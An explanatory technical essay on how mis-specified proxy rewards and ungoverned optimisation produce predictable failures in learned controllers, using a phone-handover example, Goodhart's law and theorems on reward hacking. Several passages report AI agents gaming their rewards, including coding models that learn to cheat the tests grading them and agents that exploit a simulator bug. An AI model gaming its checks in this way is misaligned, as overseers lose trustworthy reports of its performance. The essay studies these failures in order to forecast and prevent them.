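# Mis-specified proxies and ungoverned optimisation as sources of predictable failure in learned control systems

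## Learned controllers, proxy objectives and three recurring failures

A control system measures the state of something, acts on it, and measures again. A thermostat, for example, reads a room's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and then reads a temperature that its own action helped produce. This cycle is called a feedback loop. It makes control harder than one-off prediction, because a poor action changes the situation in which the controller must choose its next action.

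The rule that turns a measurement into an action is a policy. For a thermostat an engineer writes the policy by hand: heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21. In a learned control system a training procedure sets the policy, from recorded data or by trial and error. Training by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. At each step t the controller observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward r. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return,

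J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over chance and the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, describes learning-based control as the bridge between control theory and machine learning, and lists badly specified rewards among the problems that control theory's more exact way of writing objectives might ease.

### Objectives, proxies and pressure

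The true objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not they can write it down. The proxy is the measurable quantity they train or tune the system to maximise. A city that wants short journeys may measure the average speed of its cars, because speed is easier to record.

Mis-specification is a difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes how policies rank. Recording speed in miles per hour instead of kilometres per hour is harmless because it changes every score but no ranking. Leaving out the drivers who queue on the slip road may change the ranking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three kinds of mis-specification, illustrated here with the traffic example. A designer can give the right quantities the wrong weights (too little penalty for the hard acceleration that burns fuel), use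 a different quantity for the same idea (speed for journey time), or measure the right quantity over too small an area (motorways only, which pushes the jams into side streets).

Optimisation pressure is how far the search for a high proxy score moves the system away from its starting behaviour. Measuring it requires a reference policy, which is a trusted starting behaviour such as the hand-tuned rule already in service, and a way to compare the new policy with it. The usual choice is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's actions. If the reference policy changes its setting in 10 per cent of decisions and the new policy does so in 12 per cent, the divergence is about 0.002. If the new policy does so in 50 per cent, the divergence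 is about 0.51.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put these pieces into one formula. Their agent picks a distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is the reference. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When it is small, the penalty for departure dominates and behaviour stays near P₀; as it grows, only the proxy matters. Optimisation is ungoverned when nothing holds it back: no constraint, no safety margin, no stopping rule and no penalty for leaving familiar behaviour.

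### A phone between two base stations

Suppose a phone moves between base stations A and B. Once a second, a learned controller reads the signals and load of both stations and assigns the phone to one of them. A change of station is called a handover. The same controller handles every phone in the two cells, the areas that A and B cover. The operator trains it on momentary throughput, the data rate just after each decision, averaged over all phones. This measure omits two things the operator cares about. Each handover interrupts the flow of data, and phones at the edge of a cell need a usable connection even though they add little to the average.

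Engineers can choose better rewards than this proxy. The reward in *Handoff Design in User-Centric Cell-Free Massive MIMO Networks Using DRL* (2025) multiplies the data rate by the share of time left after handovers, and the reward in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Adaptive Handover Protocols* (2025) has separate penalties for bouncing between stations and for losing the link. The example is still plausible, because in *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization*, Salvatori, Vannella and colleagues (2026) trained a controller whose whole reward is the summed throughput of all cells. In simulations that included 30 cells in central Manchester, it beat the conventional rules on throughput. Rewards based on the share of phones served, or on even load, gave similar trends. The learned part only adjusts biases between neighbouring cells, and a fixed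 rule still makes each phone wait for a lasting advantage before it switches, so this optimisation is partly governed. Salvatori and colleagues name starved cell edges and oscillating handovers as known faults of static settings, but they report their own results as throughput, so it is unclear whether the learned controller has those faults too.

### Churn, boundary instability and tail concentration

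Churn means changing action, setting or policy more often than the benefit justifies. Suppose station A offers 11 megabits per second and station B offers 10 in odd seconds, and the reverse in even seconds. A policy that always takes the better station scores 11 on the proxy, and one that stays on A scores 10.5. If each handover interrupts the data for 100 milliseconds, the switching policy delivers only 9.9, so staying is better. The break-even interruption is about 45 milliseconds. Below that, switching every second is the right policy and does not count as churn. Actual interruptions can be shorter or longer than this. Xiao, Petrova and Simić (2025), in *Cell-Free Massive MIMO Under Mobility*, take 10 to 100 milliseconds as the typical range for 5G, while *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?* (2026) reports an interruption of 377 milliseconds on its testbed.

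The measure therefore needs both the number of switches per second and the change in delivered throughput when a policy makes fewer of them. In the example, delivered throughput is 0.6 megabits per second lower with one switch per second than with none.

The simulations of Xiao and colleagues show why a controller needs to account for both data rate and the interruptions caused by handovers. In their network, a group of small antennas serves each phone, and the group changes as the phone moves. A policy that always switched to the best group came close to the theoretical ceiling when interruptions were ignored, but fell far below it when they were counted. A controller rewarded for momentary data rate per unit of bandwidth achieved only half the median throughput calculated for constant switching without interruptions. Two schemes that aimed only to reduce handovers also did badly. They held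 back switches that some phones needed, which left roughly the worst-served 15 per cent of phones without a working connection.

Boundary instability is operation at a limit or decision threshold where a small disturbance changes the action or breaks a constraint. When A and B offer nearly equal rates, measurement noise can determine the choice. If B's rate is 10.00, a reading of 10.01 for A sends the phone to A, and 9.99 sends it to B. A similar problem occurs at limits. Suppose B is crowded and offers 5 megabits per second, while A's fading signal still gives 6. The policy with the highest proxy score stays on A, however close the link is to breaking, because the score has no term for the remaining margin.

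In the testbed of *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?*, the link tolerated about 23 decibels of extra signal loss, then deteriorated sharply and failed between 30 and 35 decibels. In one run, the phone stayed connected too long and lost 43 per cent of its test packets, compared with 1.9 per cent when the controller kept within the limit. These figures come from one configuration and may differ in other 5G networks.

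Two measures suit this failure. The first is how much the action changes when the input changes slightly. For a choice between two stations, this becomes the probability that an ordinary measurement error would reverse the decision. The second is the distance to the limit relative to the size of ordinary disturbances. For example, a phone 2 decibels from the limit is too close if the signal in that street varies by 5 decibels.

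Tail concentration occurs when losses gather in rare events or a small group of cases while the average improves. Suppose that, of 100 phones, the 95 near the stations get 10 megabits per second each and the five at the edge get 5, for an average of 9.75. The policy then crowds the five edge phones onto a station with no spare capacity, which frees the other station for the rest. The 95 rise to 10.5 and the five fall to zero, yet the average, which is the proxy, rises to about 9.98.

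Loss concentration is the share of total loss that falls on the worst few per cent of cases. Here, the worst 5 per cent of phones bear all of the loss. A related measure, CVaR (conditional value at risk), is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction, here 5 megabits per second per phone. Skewed losses also occur without a learned optimiser. *Meta-Learning-Based Handover Management in NextG O-RAN* (2025) reports handover-failure rates across one country's network that were so heavy-tailed that the analysis used their logarithms. Concentration would count against a proxy only if it increased as training raised average performance.

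The three names are descriptive labels, not terms from an established theory, and they overlap. For example, a phone that switches between base stations where their signals are equally strong shows boundary instability. If it keeps switching, it also shows churn, which mobile-network engineers call ping-pong.

### The argument in premises

The case for foreseeing these failures can be set out as follows.

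1. Designers train a controller on a proxy, because they cannot fully measure or write down the true objective.
2. The proxy omits at least one of these: the cost of changing the action, the margin to a limit or threshold, the way losses spread over cases.
3. Among the policies within the controller's reach, some gain proxy score at the expense of what the proxy omits, and lose more by the true objective than they gain.
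4. The optimisation is ungoverned, and strong enough to find such policies.

The trained controller will tend to fail in a way that matches what its proxy omits. The failure tends to be churn when the proxy doesn't penalise switching, boundary instability when the proxy doesn't reward margins, and tail concentration when the proxy counts only the average. Someone who knows the proxy and the training set-up can therefore foresee the failure.

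This section does not attribute a motive to the controller. Similarly, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure increases, and that the gap comes from the proxy rather than from any intent in the optimiser.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, and an engineer can check premise 2 by reading the reward function. Most of the disagreement will be about premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 depends on the controlled system, so reading the reward function will not settle it. With interruptions of 20 milliseconds, the switching policy in the example delivers 10.78 megabits per second, against 10.5 for staying, so the reward function omits something but the omission does no harm. Premise 4 depends on how the designers train the controller, and a measure like the fixed waiting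 rule in the Manchester simulations can make it false.

### What "predictable" can mean

The claim that such failures are predictable can be made in three strengths: that we can predict a failure will occur under stated conditions, what kind of failure it will be, or when it will begin. Each version of the claim needs different evidence.

Some idealised systems can be proved to fail. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy without limit. If the proxy carries too little information about the true objective, expected performance falls below a safety threshold that random behaviour could have met. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real objectives have more structure than this, so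 the theorem shows how failure can follow from the set-up but does not give a failure rate for ordinary controllers.

Pan and colleagues built nine wrong proxies for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They then trained increasingly powerful agents, mostly by enlarging the neural network, and true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Knowing only that a proxy was wrong was therefore a poor way to predict whether true reward would fall, at least in this small, hand-made set.

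Knowing how the proxy was wrong would have helped to predict failure. In their table, true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the proxy measured the right quantities but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where it used a different quantity or covered too small an area. In one traffic case, the proxy used average speed in place of journey time, and large networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway need not slow down. Someone who read the proxy carefully might have guessed this. In the video game, the same approach would have been misleading. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting little, yet the more capable agents also scored better on the true measure because they passed more checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start, which nobody could have inferred from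 the reward. Marklund and colleagues argue more generally that "no single bad outcome is inevitable", since a designer can patch any failure once someone has identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A forecast of the kind of failure should therefore name a class of behaviour, such as churn, rather than a particular act.

The timing of these failures is the hardest part to forecast. In four of the five harmful cases that Pan and colleagues reported, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew, so a smooth trend gave little warning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when language models learning to write code will start to exploit loopholes in the tests that grade them. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions cheat. How often a model cheated before training did not reliably predict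 onset, since some models with a higher starting rate took longer to reach it. A simulator fitted to ten training runs of a small model gave better predictions. On eight unseen training set-ups for a larger model, its median onset was off by 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found an earlier sign during training. They scored a coding model on how well it could judge correctness, predict what a flawed test would accept and reason about the difference. The score forecast the onset and severity of cheating while visible cheating was still rare. This method needs a run already under way, and the earlier method needs previous runs in the same environment, so neither works from the reward function alone. Both also depend on researchers being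 able to recognise an exploit when it happens, and an operator who never logs handover interruptions has no comparable record of churn.

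## Why an optimiser exploits the errors in its proxy

A proxy can be wrong and still do little damage. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π and M(π) for its proxy score, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every policy the controller could adopt. Call the policy with the highest proxy score π_M and the policy with the highest true value π_V. Then:

V(π_M) ≥ M(π_M) − ε, since the error is at most ε;

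M(π_M) ≥ M(π_V), since no policy has a higher proxy score than π_M;

M(π_V) ≥ V(π_V) − ε, since the error is at most ε for π_V as well.

Together these lines give V(π_M) ≥ V(π_V) − 2ε, so the policy chosen by the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, however hard the optimiser searches. Suppose the phone in the earlier example can change station at most once a second, and each handover interrupts the data for 1 millisecond. The proxy then overstates delivered throughput by at most 0.011 megabits per second. The policy with the best proxy score is therefore at most 0.022 megabits per second worse than the best policy, a difference the operator can ignore.

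### Errors outside familiar behaviour

The bound requires a limit on the error for every available policy, but engineers usually measure the error on the policies they already run. For example, if each switch interrupts the same phone for 100 milliseconds and an old rule switches once a minute, the phone loses a tenth of a second of data per minute and the proxy overstates throughput by about 0.02 megabits per second. An engineer who uses 0.02 as ε will expect to lose at most 0.04. The policy that switches every second has an error of 1.1, about sixty times as large, and delivers 0.6 less than staying on one station. The bound still holds, because with the correct ε of 1.1 it allows a loss of up to 2.2.

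An average error can mislead in the same way. If the old policy spends one second in a thousand in a situation where the proxy is wrong by 5 units, this adds only 0.005 to the average error. For a new policy that spends half its time there, it adds 2.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train language models on a learned score of human preferences, describes this shift. Developers fit the score to one set of responses, and optimisation then moves the model towards responses that were rare or absent in that set, so a score that predicts preferences well on the old responses may predict them poorly on the new ones. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that predictive accuracy is the wrong target for a simulator, because strong optimisers find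 and exploit its minor inaccuracies. They train the simulator against an adversary that looks for policies whose value it gets wrong. In continuous-control tasks, this cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing a policy.

Sometimes the bound holds for every policy and is still useless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an instrumental state, which is valuable only as a step towards a goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but afterwards the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward except that it adds ε, one twentieth of the goal's reward, for each step in the instrumental state. The policy with the best average proxy reward stays in that state forever. Even the best policy earns an average true reward of no more than ε per step, so a guarantee of losing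 at most 2ε allows a policy that earns no true reward.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, however small the permitted mismatch between proxy and true value, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The proof uses a proxy constructed for the purpose, which the paper calls "not particularly natural". The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on small mismatch alone, but it provides little evidence about the proxy an engineer would actually write.

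Which outputs a proxy scores wrongly can matter more than how large the errors are. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which repeatedly shifts probability towards outputs that score well. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, training can end at the bad output. If a bad output is already likely and scores above the current average but below the best output, training can stall near it for a long time. An engineer may then blame the training method for slow progress caused by the reward.

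### Selection on error

Errors that average to zero for each policy can still mislead an operator who chooses the policy with the highest score. Suppose an operator knows that its current policy is worth exactly 10. It tests 20 unfamiliar policies, each worth 9, and each test adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 20 scores averages about 10.9 and has about a 97 per cent chance of exceeding 10, so the operator will almost always replace a policy worth 10 with one worth 9.

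In every round of testing, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. Averaged over many rounds, the highest score is therefore at least the best policy's true value, and usually above it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this result to robots trained in simulators whose masses and friction coefficients vary at random. They call the gap the simulation optimisation bias, and prove that an estimate closely tied to it shrinks on average as training covers more simulated variants. In data-driven decisions, the same effect is known as the optimiser's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006).

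An inflated score does not by itself make the controller worse. If all 21 policies in the example were worth 10, the winner would fall short of its score but perform as well as any other policy. The loss occurred because the policies with uncertain scores were also worse. This is plausible when the current policy is a well-tuned rule and the alternatives are largely untested.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) measures how far an evaluation can overstate a policy's gains. It studies refugee matching, in which a model predicts where each refugee is most likely to find work and an algorithm assigns people to cities accordingly. In a simulation where no assignment could beat a random one, the usual evaluation, which uses a predictive model to score the new policy, still showed gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies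 of the real problem had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from learned policies, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

Bastani and colleagues show that the bias can persist despite the usual safeguards, including when the model is accurate on held-out data, when past decisions were random, when the model family is rich enough to include the truth, and when separate data are used to choose and evaluate the policy. Part of the reason is that methods that prevent overfitting pull estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias is small on past cases but can be large on those a new policy creates. If past decisions were random, an evaluator can avoid the model by using only cases where the past decision matches the new policy's choice, and weighting them by how likely that decision was. This method becomes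 very noisy when there are many possible actions. After receiving the critique, one of the refugee-matching teams produced model-free estimates to establish its gains, so the real programme may have helped even though the original evidence was unsound.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

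Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so a high score usually reflects both real merit and luck. If merit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a policy that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Similarly, a phone that connects to the station with the strongest of several noisy readings will tend to get a weaker signal than the reading indicated. Selection still helps on average in this model, though heavy-tailed noise can change that. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact measure can avoid this variant.

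Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the system to a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. The power a pump draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to its power use at 40 and 50 per cent of full speed. Between those speeds the line is wrong by less than 0.4 per cent of full power, but at full speed it predicts only 43 per cent of the true power, so a controller that relies on it will run the pump too fast. The other cause is a real change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. A turbine controller that shuts down at a set reading could then keep the blades turning in a dangerous wind.

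Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the system changes the relation that made the proxy useful. This can happen even when everyone understood the original relation correctly. For example, a wind-speed model used to site windmills stops being valid once the windmills slow the wind. Likewise, a lightly loaded base station offers high data rates until a controller sends every phone to it. A heating controller could also reach its target by blowing warm air at the thermostat while the room stays cold.

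Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a network gives more capacity to phones that report a weak signal, a manufacturer could design its phones to report a weaker signal than they receive. A well-known, possibly apocryphal case is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The variants often occur together, and the scheme does not estimate how often each occurs. The causal variant is always possible for a controller, because a controller acts on the system at every step. The phone that switches every second is an extremal case, because the harm from interruptions, which the proxy omits, is tiny at one switch a minute but decisive at sixty switches a minute.

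### Proxies that leave something out

In each of these variants the error could in principle fall anywhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more specific mistake, which is a proxy that ignores some of the things people care about. In their model a state of the world is a list of attributes, such as throughput, distance from link failure and service at the edge of a cell. They assume the following:

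- True utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A continuous resource constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the resource.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and is continuous and rising in each of them.
- The optimiser may take any path through possible states, as long as it approaches the highest attainable proxy score.

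They prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, and use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy score would then rise, so the state could not have been final. A controller rewarded only for throughput would therefore reduce the margin before link failure and the service at the cell's edge as far as possible, provided that each competes with throughput for the same resource.

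Suppose a base station divides its capacity between nearby phones, which get a share x, and phones at the edge of its range, which get a share y, with x + y at most 1. Each group's benefit is the square root of its share, because extra capacity matters less to a group that already has plenty. The true value is √x + √y, but the proxy is √x, which counts only the nearby phones. Both shares start at 0.2, so 60% of the capacity is idle.

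| Nearby phones, x | Edge phones, y | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy and the true value rise together until all the capacity is in use, at (0.8, 0.2). After that, the nearby phones can gain capacity only by taking it from the edge phones. Moving the last hundredth of capacity to the nearby phones raises the proxy by 0.005 and lowers the true value by 0.095. An equal division gives the highest true value, 1.41. Other paths are possible, but fully optimising this proxy always ends at (1, 0).

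The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition for unlimited losses. The condition is that, for any level of utility u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, complete optimisation of any such proxy drives true utility to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

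The square-root example cannot show such a loss, because a share of capacity cannot fall below zero. Its value even rises, from 0.89 to 1.00. The value can fall without limit if we replace √x + √y with −e^(−x) − e^(−y), use −e^(−x) as the proxy, and allow the attributes to become negative. The starting point (0.2, 0.2) then has a value of −1.64. Complete optimisation ends at −1.37 if the minimum for y is 0, at −2.85 if it is −1, and at −20.10 if it is −3.

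In the same model, every sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves true utility if two conditions hold. The proxy must include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and the optimiser must never reduce an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. A proxy can therefore pass early trials and fail later, once the optimiser has pushed the system to a state where other attributes add more utility per unit.

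### Neth's objection

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition in the main theorem, which he calls Compactness, is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not establish harm at the attributes' actual lower bounds. In his example, true utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can be negative, and the proxy is x. Compactness holds, and maximising x gives a true utility of about 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but better than one of (2, 2), where it is 4.

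Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth takes the same example and passes its utility through an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank and the optimiser ends in the same place, but Compactness fails. This objection matters for controllers because their losses often have a limit, as when a phone can lose no more than its whole connection.

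He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. If this holds, complete optimisation of the proxy does not reach the best state. Actual Balance is stricter. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor in the starting state, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If this holds, complete optimisation leaves things worse than doing nothing.

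The base-station example meets Minimal Balance because the best division gives the edge phones half of the capacity. Whether it meets Actual Balance depends on how well the station is run at the start. If it starts at (0.2, 0.2), worth 0.89, the example fails Actual Balance, because optimising the proxy moves the station to (1, 0), which is worth 1.00 and so is an improvement. If it starts at (0.3, 0.3), worth 1.10, the example meets Actual Balance, and optimising the same proxy makes the station worse.

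Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is useful in practice because an engineer can ask, for each omitted quantity, whether any gain in the proxy could make up for that quantity being as bad as possible. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. The theorem covers proxies that omit attributes, but not those that include every attribute and give them the wrong weights.

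### When a proxy cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe however the optimiser searches. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another policy, and unhackable otherwise. Two policies that tie on either reward do not make the rewards hackable.

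Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, assigning 1 to each room never ranks a worse choice above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

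The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is no longer safe when the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

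Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general for systems with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same value, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Any set of policies with volume contains policies that differ in this way, so the result still holds for only those policies whose proxy scores are close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

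The position is better with a finite list of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, then for any true reward there is an informative proxy that is unhackable even though it does not rank every policy as the true reward does. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the designer's proxy may not be one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict. Any reversal counts against a proxy, however small it is and however unlikely the optimiser is to find the policy involved. An excellent policy with a low proxy score also counts against the proxy, although optimisation would rarely lead to that policy. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues therefore supports only part of premise 3 in the argument for foreseeing failures. Almost any imperfect proxy allows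 some policy to gain score while losing true value, but the premise also requires that the controller can reach that policy. If the theorem carries over to the more complex simulators of Pan and colleagues, all nine of their wrong proxies were hackable, though only five did harm.

Restricting the policies a controller can choose from can make it possible to check whether its proxy ever ranks a worse policy above a better one. Suppose the controller may choose only among ten hysteresis margins, which set how far another station's signal must exceed the current one's before a phone switches. An engineer can measure momentary throughput and delivered data for all ten and check whether any margin has higher throughput than another but delivers less data. Nobody can make that comparison for every policy that a large neural network could represent.

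## How the damage grows with optimisation pressure

The base station that divided its capacity between nearby and edge phones gained true value until its spare capacity ran out, then began to lose value. A turning point can also appear without a shared resource, because optimisation pressure moves probability towards whichever outcomes score highest on the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a system produces one of three outcomes at random. The proxy is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to true value.

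| Outcome | Starting probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, this proxy correlates well with the true value (0.88), because the third outcome, where it is most misleading, occurs only once in fifty draws.

Optimisation then multiplies each starting probability by exp(proxy/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means more pressure. The resulting distribution maximises Marklund and colleagues' formula, which is λ times expected proxy reward, minus KL divergence, with λ = 1/β. Gans gives a true value of 0.743 at the start and a limit of 0.4 under extreme pressure. The rows in between follow from the same formula.

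| β | First | Second | Third | Expected proxy | Expected true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The true value peaks at about 0.862, near β = 0.035, and drops below its starting level once β is under about 0.008. It rises before it falls because weak pressure acts mainly on the large gap in the proxy's scores, and only strong pressure has much effect on the small one. The proxy correctly scores the first outcome 0.14 above the second, but wrongly scores the third 0.02 above the first. At β = 0.05, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the first outcome against the second by 16, but the odds of the third against the first by only 1.5. At β = 0.001,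 that last factor is about 485 million.

In general, as 1/β grows, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value under the current distribution. The expected proxy score changes at a rate equal to the proxy's variance, which is never negative, so it cannot fall. The true value keeps rising only while it is positively correlated with the proxy under the current distribution. A positive correlation in the starting distribution therefore guarantees only an initial improvement.

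A wrong proxy does not always lead to a decline. If the third outcome scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the expected true value would climb all the way to 0.9 as pressure increased. The proxy would still wrongly rank the third outcome above the second, but it would rank the best outcome first, and under extreme pressure the result depends only on which outcome ranks first.

### The turning point in reinforcement learning

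A controller that acts repeatedly has far more than three options, and they constrain one another. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain the turning point for such controllers. Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat a policy's return as a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. With finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies form a flat-faced solid whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and training on it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

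The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is. At an angle of zero, the two rank all policies identically. At any angle under 90 degrees, a step along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, as long as the policy is in the interior of the solid. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction and has to move along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

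A two-dimensional example shows how further training on a proxy can reduce the true reward. Let x and y be the changes in two frequencies since the start of training, with 2x + y limited to at most 3 and y to at most 3. The proxy is x + y and the true reward is x + 0.2y, so their directions are about 34 degrees apart. Training first moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which raises the proxy to 2 and the true reward to 1.2. There it reaches the first limit, so raising y by two units now requires lowering x by one. Training ends at (0, 3), where the proxy has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 0.6.

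In a larger system, the path of steepest ascent on the proxy meets many faces of the feasible region, and true reward can start to fall at each turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases along this path. The path therefore bends further and further from the direction of the proxy, and later turns are more dangerous than early ones. Practical training methods follow this path only roughly.

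Karwowski and colleagues measured how often a decline occurs by training agents in small artificial environments (grids, trees and randomly generated systems). They drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward in growing proportions, which gave ten proxies of varying quality. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3 per cent showed a decline. Declines were milder for agents that gave less weight to the future. The 19.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often engineers will meet the problem, because it includes drops of any size and engineers do not write rewards by blending in random ones. It is still evidence against treating the decline as a law, since about four in five of these imperfect proxies were fully optimised without one.

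### Stopping early, and what it costs

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer chooses an angle θ and asserts that the true reward lies within θ of the proxy. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be if the step went straight along the proxy's direction.

In the two-dimensional example, the straight path gains 1.41 units of proxy per unit of distance, and the path along the limit gains 0.45, a ratio of 0.32. If the designer allows for an error of 34 degrees, the threshold is 0.55 and training stops at (1, 1), where the true reward on this path is highest. If the designer is sure that the error is at most 18 degrees, the threshold is 0.31 and training continues. If the designer is right, continuing is correct, because no true reward within 18 degrees of the proxy decreases along the limit.

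The rule guarantees that no step lowers any true reward within angle θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance only shrinks along the path, as in steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the best worst-case outcome of any point on the path. The rule prevented the decline every time in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

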